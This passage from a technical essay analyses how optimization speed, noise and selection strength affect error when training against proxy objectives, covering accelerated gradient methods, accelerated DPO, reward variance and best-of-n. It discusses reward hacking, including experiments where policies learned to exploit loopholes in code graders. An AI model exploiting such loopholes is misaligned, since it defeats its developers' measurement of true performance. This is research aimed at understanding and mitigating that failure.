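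With $\kappa = 100$, gradient descent takes 400 steps to reduce a large shortfall fourfold, and the fast method takes 39. Gradient descent's error bound levels off at $2\delta$, and the fast method's at about $53\delta$. Acceleration multiplies the final bound by a factor of order $\sqrt\kappa$, which is fixed by the problem and does not grow with the length of the run. Switching from the fast method to gradient descent partway helps here too, lowering the bound from about $53\delta$ towards $2\delta$ in a few more rounds.

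### Independent noise

All of these bounds allow for the worst case, in which the errors harm the method as much as possible. But random errors that are independent from step to step and zero on average partly cancel.

Aybat, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Accelerated Gradient Methods for Smooth Strongly Convex Functions*, add noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each coordinate of every gradient. With constant step sizes, the method never settles on a point, but its expected shortfall on a quadratic function approaches a fixed level. They measure robustness by this level divided by $\sigma^2$, so a smaller number is better. For gradient descent with step size $\alpha$ it is

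$$\alpha \sum_i \frac{1}{2(2 - \alpha\lambda_i)} ,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the curvatures of the function along its axes. Larger steps always make gradient descent noisier. The accelerated method has a second setting, the momentum, which determines how much of the previous movement carries over into the next step. Their formulas give these values for a function of two variables with curvatures 0.1 and 1:

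| Method | Step size | Momentum | Distance left after each step, without noise | Final shortfall divided by $\sigma^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1 | 0 | 90% | 0.76 |
| Accelerated | 0.1 | 0.82 | 90% | 0.23 |
| Accelerated | 0.5 | 0.63 | 78% | 0.55 |
| Accelerated | 1 | 0.52 | 68% | 0.99 |

The fourth column is the long-run rate. Compared with gradient descent at step size 1, the accelerated method can be equally fast with less than a third of the noise, or both faster and less noisy. Only the most aggressive setting is noisier. Momentum spreads the influence of each gradient over many steps, so the method responds to roughly a running average of the gradients, in which independent errors partly cancel. Averaging does not remove an error that always points the same way. Aybat and colleagues contrast their result with that of Devolder and colleagues, who found that deterministic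 errors accumulate.

Without strong convexity, acceleration still does not increase the error from noise. Aybat and colleagues cite a result from Devolder's thesis for methods whose step sizes shrink over time. After $k$ steps, the expected shortfall is of order $LR^2/k + \sigma R/\sqrt{k}$ for gradient descent and $LR^2/k^2 + \sigma R/\sqrt{k}$ for the accelerated version. The noise term is the same in both and shrinks as $k$ grows.

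A user can also average several noisy gradients before each step. Gasnikov and colleagues show that a large enough batch preserves the accelerated number of steps. If $L = R = \sigma = 1$ and we ignore constant factors, reaching a shortfall of 0.01 takes 10 accelerated steps with 1,000 samples each. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent also needs 10,000 samples but must process them one after another, whereas a computer can process each batch of 1,000 in parallel.

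Part of the error in language model training is random, because each update is based on a limited sample of responses. Larger batches reduce this error, but they don't correct a reward model that overrates a certain kind of response, since it does so in every batch.

### One fixed wrong objective

Developers often keep the reward model fixed while they train the policy against it. The optimizer then receives the gradients of a single function, and the error at any given point is the same every time. Let $f$ be the true loss, meaning the true reward with its sign reversed, and let $p$ be the proxy loss. Suppose they differ by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere. If $\hat{x}$ minimizes $p$ and $x^*$ minimizes $f$, then

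$$f(\hat{x}) \;\le\; p(\hat{x}) + \varepsilon \;\le\; p(x^*) + \varepsilon \;\le\; f(x^*) + 2\varepsilon .$$

The first and last inequalities use the bound on the difference between the two functions, and the middle one holds because $\hat{x}$ minimizes the proxy loss. Optimizing the proxy perfectly therefore gives a true loss at most $2\varepsilon$ above its minimum. This bound does not depend on the step size, the momentum or the number of steps. If the optimizer stops at a point whose proxy loss is $\eta$ above the minimum, the bound becomes $2\varepsilon + \eta$, and a faster method only makes $\eta$ shrink sooner.

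The argument does not require convexity, and it also applies to policies. If the proxy reward of every response is within $\varepsilon$ of its true reward, then any policy's average proxy reward is within $\varepsilon$ of its average true reward.

The factor of 2 cannot be improved. Suppose one response has a true reward of 1 and another has $1 - 2\varepsilon$, and the proxy gives both a score of $1 - \varepsilon$. An optimizer that breaks the tie by picking the second response loses the full $2\varepsilon$. Adding a constant to every score does not change which response wins, so $\varepsilon$ only has to bound the error that remains after the best constant shift.

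If $p$ is also smooth and convex, the fast method has an exact oracle for it. Its true shortfall after $k$ steps is then at most

$$\frac{2LR^2}{(k+1)(k+2)} + 2\varepsilon ,$$

where $R$ is now the distance from the start to the proxy's optimum. Nothing accumulates. Unlimited accumulation therefore requires answers that do not come from one smooth convex function lying close to the true one.

The assumption is demanding because it must hold everywhere, and a reward model's errors may have no useful bound far from its training data. The guarantee is only an upper bound, so the true loss can still fall and then rise again on the way to the proxy's optimum.

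A one-variable example shows this happening. Let the true loss be $\tfrac12(x-1)^2$ and the proxy loss $\tfrac12(x-1.1)^2$, and start gradient descent on the proxy at $x = 0$. With step size $h$, the position after $k$ steps is

$$x_k = 1.1\,\big(1 - (1-h)^k\big).$$

The method is heading for 1.1, so it passes the true optimum at 1 on the way. This happens when $(1-h)^k$ falls below $1/11$, which is at step 23 for $h = 0.1$ and at step 11 for $h = 0.2$. The true loss, which starts at 0.5, develops as follows:

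| Step | True loss, step size 0.1 | True loss, step size 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.151 | 0.034 |
| 11 | 0.030 | 0.00002 |
| 23 | 0.000003 | 0.0044 |
| 50 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| 100 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |

Which run looks better depends on the step at which they are compared. The faster run is better at step 11 but more than a thousand times worse at step 23. Both runs come very close to zero true loss before ending at 0.005. Doubling the step size halves the time before the developer should stop, but it hardly changes the lowest loss reached. The two minima differ slightly only because larger steps land less precisely on the optimum.

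With step size 0.1 and its usual growing momentum, Nesterov's method passes the true optimum at step 10 and then overshoots the proxy's optimum, reaching about 1.16 at step 15. The true loss there is 0.013. The method then turns back, and its true loss also settles at 0.005. Acceleration therefore adds no error in the end, but stopping training during the overshoot can leave a larger one.

Every path from 0 to 1.1 must cross 1 when there is only one variable, but two methods working with many variables can reach the same proxy optimum by different routes, and one may pass closer to the true optimum.

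### Early stopping in statistics

Least-squares regression is a many-variable version of this problem that statisticians have studied in detail. An algorithm chooses coefficients to minimize the average squared error on $n$ training examples, but the aim is a low expected error on new data. The training error is a fixed proxy for that expected error. The coefficients that minimize it fit the noise in the sample, so stopping the algorithm before it reaches them often helps.

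Pagliana and Rosasco (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Accelerated Methods in Hilbert Spaces*, compared gradient descent with two accelerated methods, Nesterov's and a variant of the older heavy-ball method. Their basic theorem assumes bounded outputs, a large enough sample and the existence of a best set of coefficients. Up to constants, with high probability, the excess error on new data after $t$ steps is at most

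$$\frac{1}{t} + \frac{t}{n} \;\text{ for gradient descent,} \qquad \frac{1}{t^2} + \frac{t^2}{n} \;\text{ for the accelerated methods.}$$

The first term is the error that would remain after $t$ steps even with unlimited data. The second is how far the run on the sample has drifted from the run on unlimited data. Acceleration shrinks the first term faster but also makes the second grow faster.

The two bounds have the same form, with $t^2$ in place of $t$. Ten accelerated steps correspond to a hundred steps of gradient descent, both in progress and in damage from noise. The best stopping times are therefore about $\sqrt{n}$ and $n^{1/4}$, and both methods reach an excess error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, which matches known lower bounds for this setting. With $n = 10{,}000$ and the constants ignored:

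| Steps | Gradient descent | Accelerated methods |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.101 | 0.020 |
| 20 | 0.052 | 0.043 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 1.000 |
| 200 | 0.025 | 4.000 |

At 100 steps, the accelerated methods' bound is fifty times as large as gradient descent's, yet both reach 0.020 at their best stopping times. Pagliana and Rosasco conclude that acceleration in general saves computation and should not be expected to improve accuracy. The table also shows that stopping at the wrong time raises the bound more with acceleration. Running for twice the ideal number of steps raises it from 0.020 to 0.025 for gradient descent and to 0.043 for the accelerated methods.

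These are upper bounds with unspecified constants, so one method's best result could still be moderately better than the other's. Sheng and Ali (2022), in *Accelerated Gradient Flow*, obtained sharper results by letting the step size shrink to zero, which turns each method into a continuous process. They could then calculate each method's error exactly, measured as the expected squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients. Their benchmark was *ridge regression*, which adds a penalty on the squared size of the coefficients. Since the runs start with all coefficients at zero, this penalizes distance from the starting point, much like the KL penalty in RLHF.

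In a model where the true coefficients are random, no estimator has a lower average error than ridge regression with the ideal penalty. Gradient descent stopped at the ideal time has at most 1.08 times that error, and Nesterov's method has at most 1.60 times. These bounds hold for any data matrix, so acceleration increases error by at most a modest constant factor when the user stops at the right time. The increase in a typical problem may be smaller than 60%.

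Sheng and Ali found no such guarantee for Nesterov's method away from that time. Depending on the problem's curvatures, the part of its error that comes from noise can grow quickly and without limit compared with that of ridge regression at a matching penalty. The error also tends to oscillate instead of falling to a single minimum and then rising. A user who stops when the error first rises may therefore be reacting to a temporary increase, and Sheng and Ali advise caution with early stopping for accelerated methods.

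## What happens when policy training is made faster

Nesterov momentum also works on language models. *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (He, Yuan and Gu, 2024) adds it to repeated rounds of preference training. In the paper's error bound, more momentum reduces the error from unfinished optimization but increases the error from limited data.

### Momentum between rounds of preference training

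The starting point is direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO inverts the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which shows that any policy $\pi$ is the best one for the reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, up to a constant for each prompt. It then substitutes this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the policy directly to the preference data.

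The accelerated method repeats three steps, starting from the reference policy:

1. The current policy $\pi_t$ generates responses, and a judge picks better and worse ones.
2. DPO fits a new policy $\hat\pi_{t+1}$ to these choices, with $\pi_t$ as the reference.
3. An extrapolation step pushes the new policy further in the direction it has just moved:

$$\log \pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) = \log \hat\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) + \alpha\big(\log \hat\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) - \log \hat\pi_t(y\mid x)\big) + \text{constant}.$$

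With $\alpha = 0$, this is ordinary iterated DPO. With $\alpha = 0.3$, a response whose log probability rose by 1 since the previous fitted policy gains another 0.3. The method skips the extrapolation after the last round. *Model extrapolation*, an earlier technique, takes a single such step beyond a finished model, and He and colleagues treat it as the one-round case.

To see what the extra push does, let $r_i$ be the reward implied by round $i$. After three rounds with $\alpha = 0.3$, the fitted policy is proportional to

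$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{(1.39\,r_0 + 1.30\,r_1 + r_2)/\beta}.$$

In ordinary iterated DPO, all three weights are 1. If every round recovers the same reward $r$, the accelerated policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{3.69\,r/\beta}$ and the ordinary one to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{3r/\beta}$. The accelerated policy is further from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, but an ordinary run with a slightly smaller $\beta$ would reach the same policy. In this idealized case, acceleration therefore doesn't change the true reward at a given KL divergence.

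The bound covers the case in which the rounds differ because each has only $N$ comparisons. With probability at least $1-p$, the shortfall in true reward after about $T$ rounds is at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{(1-\alpha)\beta}{T}\right) + O\!\left(\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)\beta}\sqrt{\frac{(T+1)\sum_t \kappa_t\,\log(T|\Pi|/p)}{N}}\right).$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model can represent, and the tilde omits logarithmic factors. The policy $\pi_t$ supplied the data for round $t$, and the coefficient $\kappa_t$ is large when the final policy often gives responses that $\pi_t$ rarely produced.

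Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.5 halves the first term and doubles the second, so this is the same kind of trade-off as in convex optimization. It is milder, though. A fixed $\alpha$ improves the optimization error only by a constant factor, whereas Nesterov's method improves the rate itself. Ordinary iterated DPO also accumulates error in this bound, which gradient descent does not. If the $\kappa_t$ stay near a constant, the second term grows in proportion to $T$ even at $\alpha = 0$. (He and colleagues summarize the growth as $\sqrt{T}$, which leaves out the growth of the sum.)

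Apart from the $\kappa_t$, the bound depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$ only through the product $(1-\alpha)\beta$, so extrapolating with $\alpha = 0.5$ changes it just as halving the KL penalty in an ordinary run would. If one also ignores the logarithms, the bound's lowest value is the same for every $\alpha$, and a run with $\alpha = 0.5$ reaches it in half as many rounds as an ordinary run. Early stopping in regression follows the same pattern. In practice, a faster run may raise the $\kappa_t$ because it moves further from the policies that generated its early data.

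The statistical error also differs from the adversarial error of an inexact oracle because more data reduces it. Four times as many comparisons per round would offset the doubling caused by $\alpha = 0.5$. This result depends on the theorem's assumptions that the labels follow the true reward and that the model can represent every policy the updates require. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, drop such assumptions. They prove that when the policy model is too limited, DPO can fall short of the best policy that model can represent, even with unlimited data. Two-stage RLHF can likewise end with a suboptimal policy when its reward model cannot represent the true reward. The accelerated bound has no term for such errors, so it doesn't show how momentum affects them.

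### The Mistral-7B experiment

He and colleagues tested the method on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, the model generated five pairs of responses per prompt. A small reward model called PairRM ranked them, and DPO trained the model on the top and bottom responses. GPT-4-Turbo then compared the trained model's answers to 805 test prompts with its own. The win rates below include a statistical correction for length, because judges tend to favor longer answers.

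| Round | Ordinary: win rate | Ordinary: characters per answer | Accelerated: win rate | Accelerated: characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.35% | 2,369 | 25.35% | 2,369 |
| 2 | 26.92% | 2,529 | 29.56% | 2,636 |
| 3 | 29.95% | 2,736 | 31.73% | 2,950 |

Two accelerated rounds roughly matched three ordinary ones. After the first round, the extrapolation step alone raised the win rate from 25.35% to 28.23%, with no new data or training.

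The size of the gain is uncertain. After the first round, extrapolating with $\alpha = 0.2$ gave 25.30% and $\alpha = 0.4$ gave 24.40%, both three or four points below the result with $\alpha = 0.3$. These differences are larger than the final lead of 1.78 points. The reported checkpoints also come from different epochs, the first for the second accelerated round and the third for the second ordinary round.

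Answer length offers some evidence of how momentum affects a systematic error. PairRM tends to rank longer responses higher, so answers grew in both runs. Extrapolating after the first round lengthened them from 2,369 to 2,640 characters, because the step extends everything the update changed, including any bias it picked up. But at a similar win rate, the accelerated model's answers were slightly shorter than the ordinary model's (2,636 characters against 2,736), roughly as expected if both runs follow the same path at different speeds.

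The experiment cannot measure the true-reward loss, because GPT-4-Turbo's rating is another proxy. The benchmark's judge agrees with human annotators only 68.1% of the time. If training made answers less correct but raised the ratings language models give them, the win rate could rise while the true reward fell. PairRM and GPT-4-Turbo may share such biases, and the length correction removes only one of them. The experiment also does not compare the two runs at equal KL divergence.

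The model's average score fell in both runs on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. The average was 7.64 before training, 7.43 after the ordinary run and 7.53 after the accelerated one, so acceleration again did not visibly worsen the decline. The decline came from mathematics, coding and reasoning, which the training data did not target.

### Averaging errors over rounds

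When a policy takes many actions in a row, errors can also spread from one step to another. Reinforcement learning theory usually discounts a reward $m$ steps ahead by multiplying it by $\gamma^m$, with $\gamma$ below 1. *Value iteration* estimates the long-run value of each action and repeatedly updates the estimate to the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the best estimated value at the next step.

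Suppose each update introduces an error of at most $\varepsilon$. Later updates shrink old errors by a factor of $\gamma$ each time, so the total error in an estimate is at most

$$\varepsilon(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

A policy that always takes the action with the highest estimate can therefore lose up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ by picking the wrong one. It can repeat this mistake at every step, so the total loss can reach $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. For $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 20,000 times $\varepsilon$. Approximate policy iteration, which evaluates a whole policy before improving it, has the same $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ factor.

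Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, proved that a KL penalty toward the previous policy improves this bound in two ways. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ becomes $1/(1-\gamma)$, and it multiplies the average of the errors instead of an accumulated sum. The averaging comes from the form of the update. If $q_k$ is the estimate in round $k$ and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, then

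$$\pi_{k+1} \propto \pi_k\, e^{q_k/\lambda}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi_{k+1} \propto \pi_0\, e^{(q_0 + q_1 + \dots + q_k)/\lambda}.$$

The policy depends on the sum of all estimates so far, so errors of opposite sign cancel. Without the penalty, the policy would follow only the latest estimate. An error that is the same in every round, such as one from a frozen reward model, does not cancel.

Theorists call this family of updates *policy mirror descent*. Neural networks violate some of the theorem's assumptions, and their errors may be correlated across rounds because each round usually starts from the previous round's network. *StaQ* (2025) reports a direct check in small environments where exact values can be computed. The averaged error still fell below the latest single error as the rounds went on.

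One reason faster training can increase error, even when the policy moves the same distance, is that it averages over fewer independent estimates. Suppose each round's estimate has an independent error with variance $s^2$. After $n$ rounds, the exponent contains $n/\lambda$ times the true value, plus noise of variance $ns^2/\lambda^2$. Halving $\lambda$ reaches the same multiple of the true value in $n/2$ rounds but doubles the noise variance to $2ns^2/\lambda^2$. If the faster run collects twice as many samples per round, the difference disappears, so the extra noise comes from using less data rather than from taking larger steps. The bound for accelerated preference optimization doesn't account for independent errors partly cancelling, since it adds up the rounds' errors as if they all had the same sign.

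RLHF often treats a whole response as a single action, so an error has no later steps to spread to and the factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$ drop out. These factors matter more for agents that act many times before receiving a reward.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Training can also be too slow. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that a reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still train a policy more slowly than an inaccurate one. The speed depends on the *reward variance*, which measures how widely the scores differ among responses the starting policy is likely to give.

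The mechanism is easiest to see in a policy with one adjustable number, or *logit*, for each response. The gradient of the average reward with respect to the logit of response $y$ is

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. Suppose three responses are equally likely. Scores of −1, 0 and 1 give the same ranking as scores of −0.01, 0 and 0.01, but the second set gives gradients a hundred times smaller. Responses with very different scores hardly affect the gradient if the policy almost never produces them.

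For language models in general, Razin and colleagues show that the time needed to raise any reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance a thousandfold raises this minimum time tenfold. The proof shows that low variance makes the objective's higher derivatives small as well as its gradient, so the gradient cannot grow quickly during training.

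Their second theorem concerns the simpler policies with one logit per response. A perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward, while another that ranks almost every pair wrongly raises it quickly. This happens when the second model gives one truly good response a much higher score than all the others. Best-of-$n$ selection, however, uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

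To test this, Razin and colleagues used a large reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and trained five proxies on its labels. Each proxy's training set contained a different share of preference pairs sampled from the starting policy, Pythia-2.8B. A sixth reward model kept ArmoRM's ranking but shrank the differences between its scores. The researchers normalized all the reward models' scores to a common scale.

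| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Same ranking as the true reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

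After one pass through the training prompts, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83. Accuracy alone correlated negatively with the gain, partly because the comparison included a perfectly accurate reward model whose rewards had been deliberately compressed. Training with that model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes, training on one proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did.

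The advantage did not last. With longer training on a proxy, the true reward leveled off sooner and could fall. The more accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward at a smaller KL divergence. A high-variance proxy can therefore give a higher true reward than a more accurate one after the same number of training steps, but a lower one at the same KL divergence.

High reward variance does not help if the reward model is inaccurate. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the model with the highest reward variance for every starting policy produced the largest gains in proxy reward. But that model was inaccurate, and the gains did not lead to higher true reward.

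### Learning rates, sample sizes and equal distance

A clean test of speed would change only the learning rate (the step size of the training algorithm), the batch size or the optimizer, and compare true reward at equal KL divergence. Few published experiments come close to this. Lambert lists changing the optimizer as one way to limit overoptimization, but the experiments from 2025 and 2026 described here do not isolate its effect at equal KL divergence.

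In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) varied the learning rate on the Reddit summarization task. They replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading probability over many responses. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters all overoptimized. At $10^{-7}$, the smallest and largest models trained stably, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized even at $5 \times 10^{-8}$. That model trained stably at $10^{-6}$ with a KL penalty instead of the entropy bonus.

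A higher learning rate was clearly more dangerous in the runs without a KL penalty. But the runs with higher learning rates also moved the policy further in the same number of steps, so they don't show whether speed or distance was responsible. The 2.8-billion-parameter model still drifted and overoptimized even when Çağatan and Akgün tightened the limit on each update to as little as $10^{-4}$. They ran each configuration only once and used a language model as the judge, so the middle-sized model's odd behavior could be chance.

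Sampling more responses per prompt can have the opposite effect to the one convex theory suggests. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs on programming problems with deliberate loopholes in the grading. It defines the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses exploited a loophole. Both the learning rate and the number of responses per prompt affected the onset, and more responses could make it earlier.

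Larger samples reduce random error in the gradient, but they also make it easier to find a rare exploit. If the starting policy exploits a loophole once in 1,000 attempts, a sample of 16 responses has a 1.6% chance of containing the exploit, and a sample of 64 has a 6.2% chance. Once the exploit appears, training reinforces it. However, Deng and colleagues count training steps, and a step with 64 responses uses four times as many samples as one with 16. Exploitation that begins after fewer steps does not necessarily begin after fewer samples or fewer nats.

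The timing of faster training may also matter. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) compares functions that transform the reward model's score before it is used in training. Functions that gave large gradients early and then flattened gradually did well. One that started slowly and then changed abruptly led to lower early win rates and later reward hacking. Starting fast and then slowing down resembles the switching method for inexact oracles, but this experiment changed the reward function as well as the pace.

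*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a comparison at equal KL divergence. They trained summarization models with a KL penalty and periodically reset its reference to the current policy. In theory, $i$ rounds with penalty $\beta$ have the same optimal policy as one round with penalty $\beta/i$, because the exponents add up as they do in iterated DPO. If only the optimal policy mattered, one round with the weaker penalty would work as well as the resets.

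In a plot of gold score against KL divergence for Pythia 1B, the runs with resets did better than ordinary runs at any penalty weight. The gold reward model scored the summaries from the reset runs above the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% for ordinary training. Resets also improved results for two of the three other models, while the largest Qwen model scored about the same either way (82.0% and 82.5%).

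Resets worked better but required many more gradient steps. Ackermann and colleagues found that the gradient shrank only after the proxy reward had stopped rising, and that the reward model then became more accurate on the policy's current responses. They argue that continued training moves the policy to flatter regions, where small changes in its parameters have little effect on the proxy reward and the proxy is more trustworthy.

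Training the policy slowly may not be essential for limiting error, and experiments that directly penalize the size of the gradient support this. In one set of mathematics experiments, the penalty increased the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but the whole step took only about 1% longer because generating the responses took 7.4 seconds. On grade-school problems with a language model as the judge, ordinary training reduced a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 55.5% and training with the gradient penalty raised it to 67.8%. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the gradient penalty could also favor a flat region where the proxy is wrong.

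Two other results bear on whether distance alone determines the outcome. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) presents a method that restricts the policy to responses covered by the reward model's training data. The method avoided overoptimization at larger KL divergences than those at which an ordinary KL penalty failed. By contrast, *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares PPO with an algorithm that learns action values and finds nearly the same relationship between reward-model score and KL divergence for both. This match is only weak evidence of what a faster method would do, because the two algorithms trained at similar speeds and the score is not an independent true reward.

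## Why selecting on a noisy score can lower the true reward

Best-of-$n$ selection involves no gradient steps, so it shows the effect of strength without speed. Its only setting is $n$, the number of candidates. Write the proxy reward of a response as

$$U = V + X,$$

where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. Whether a larger $n$ raises or lowers the average $V$ of the kept response depends on how often $X$ takes extreme values and on whether $X$ varies with $V$.

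### Gaussian errors widen the gap without doing harm

Suppose $V$ and $X$ are independent and Gaussian with mean zero. Then a response with proxy reward $u$ has an expected true reward of

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = h^2 u, \qquad h^2 = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}.$$

If the two variances are equal, on average half of any unusually high score is luck. Let $M_n$ be the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard Gaussian. On average, best-of-$n$ raises the proxy reward by $M_n\sqrt{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}$ and the true reward by $h^2$ times as much. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the same formula to AI systems that test several changes to themselves and keep the one that scores best. It identifies the formula with the "breeder's equation".

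With both variances equal to 1, the gains are:

| $n$ | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy gain | True gain | Proxy gap | True gain with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Between $n = 10$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the proxy gap and the gain in true reward both more than double. The noise removes about 29% of the gain a perfect score would have given, at every $n$, but stronger selection never lowers the true reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that $M_n$ approaches $\sqrt{2\log n}$, so doubling the gain eventually requires raising the number of candidates to the fourth power.

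The KL column uses the formula of Gao and colleagues, which follows from the ranking alone. Give each response a quantile $u$ between 0 and 1 according to its proxy reward. Under the reference policy all quantiles are equally likely, while the highest of $n$ draws has density $n u^{n-1}$. Under that density the average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$, so

$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

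The formula is exact if no two draws tie. If the same response can come up twice, it is an upper bound.

### A score with no expected gap

Decision analysts call the proxy gap the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied a decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option is worth less on average than its estimate, because overestimated options are more likely to be picked. If three options are all worth zero and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85.

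The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ. It is 0.54 if the three values are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 if they are two apart. These figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler issued in 2007. The original paper understated them as 0.22 and 0.05.

The effect can occur with a single candidate if there is a threshold for accepting it. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* describes a harmful change with a true effect of $-e$ and measurement noise of standard deviation $e$. The change looks beneficial about 16% of the time, and when it does, the measurement overstates its effect by $1.53e$ on average.

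"Unbiased" here means that the estimates are right on average for a given true value. Selection, however, goes by the score, so what matters is whether the true value is right on average for a given score. A score with that property is *calibrated*. Let $D$ be everything the selector knows, and give each candidate the score $S_i = \mathbb{E}[V_i \mid D]$. The chosen candidate $I$ depends only on $D$, so

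$$\mathbb{E}[V_I \mid D] = S_I .$$

The expected gap is zero no matter how hard one selects. *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (2016) discusses this as the statistician Philip Dawid's "selection paradox", in which a Bayesian reaches the same conclusion about an option whether it was fixed in advance or picked after seeing the data.

In the Gaussian example with equal variances, the calibrated score is $U/2$. The best of 1,000 responses now has an average score of 2.29 and an average true reward of 2.29. Halving every score doesn't change the ranking, so the same response is selected as before. The proxy gap in the table above therefore came entirely from the scale of the scores, and removing it would not improve any answer.

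Calibration can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose true rewards have mean 0 and variance 1. Response A scores 1.5 with an error variance of 0.25, and response B scores 2 with an error variance of 3. Their expected true rewards are $1.5/1.25 = 1.2$ and $2/4 = 0.5$, so calibration switches the choice from B to A. Smith and Winkler proposed this remedy of combining each estimate with prior knowledge and ranking the options by the result.

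Picking the highest $S_i$ gives the largest expected true reward any rule could reach with the same information, and adding candidates never lowers it. So stronger selection on an imperfect score need not reduce the true reward. The zero-gap result also holds for the ideal policy under a KL penalty if the score is calibrated for each prompt, because that policy reweights responses by their scores alone. Unlike the ideal policy, gradient training can create a gap by shifting probability among responses with equal scores toward those the score overrates.

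Calibration is hard to achieve for the highest scores, where data are scarce and most selection happens. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), who work on online experiments at Meta, warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably more so under selection. Calibration also depends on the training loss. Gans (2026) explains in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* that a model learns calibrated probabilities from a *strictly proper* loss, one that is lowest when the model outputs its actual probability estimate. Penalizing one type of mistake more heavily than the other breaks this property. A Bradley–Terry reward model has a different problem, since its scores are on a log-odds scale with an arbitrary zero and are not expected true rewards.

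### When the best-scoring responses are worse

Let $Q(u)$ be the average true reward of responses at proxy quantile $u$. The average true reward of best-of-$n$ is then

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du .$$

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that this makes the very top of the ranking decisive. At $n = 64$, nearly half of all selected responses come from the top 1%. They prove that if $Q$ never falls as $u$ rises, the true reward never falls as $n$ grows. If $Q$ rises to a single peak and then falls, the true reward of best-of-$n$ also has at most one peak.

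For an example, take $Q(u) = u - u^{100}$. True reward rises with the proxy up to about the 95th percentile and then drops to zero at the very top. The integral works out to $\frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{n}{n+100}$:

| $n$ | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true reward | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

The best choice is $n = 10$, and at $n = 100$ selection has lost everything it gained.

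Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this rise and fall "an inevitable property of a broad class of inference-time mechanisms". Their theorem rests on three assumptions:

1. No two responses have the same proxy reward, so every score corresponds to a quantile.
2. Turning up the selection setting, such as $n$, always shifts relative probability toward higher scores, in a smooth way that best-of-$n$ satisfies.
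3. The true reward is bounded.

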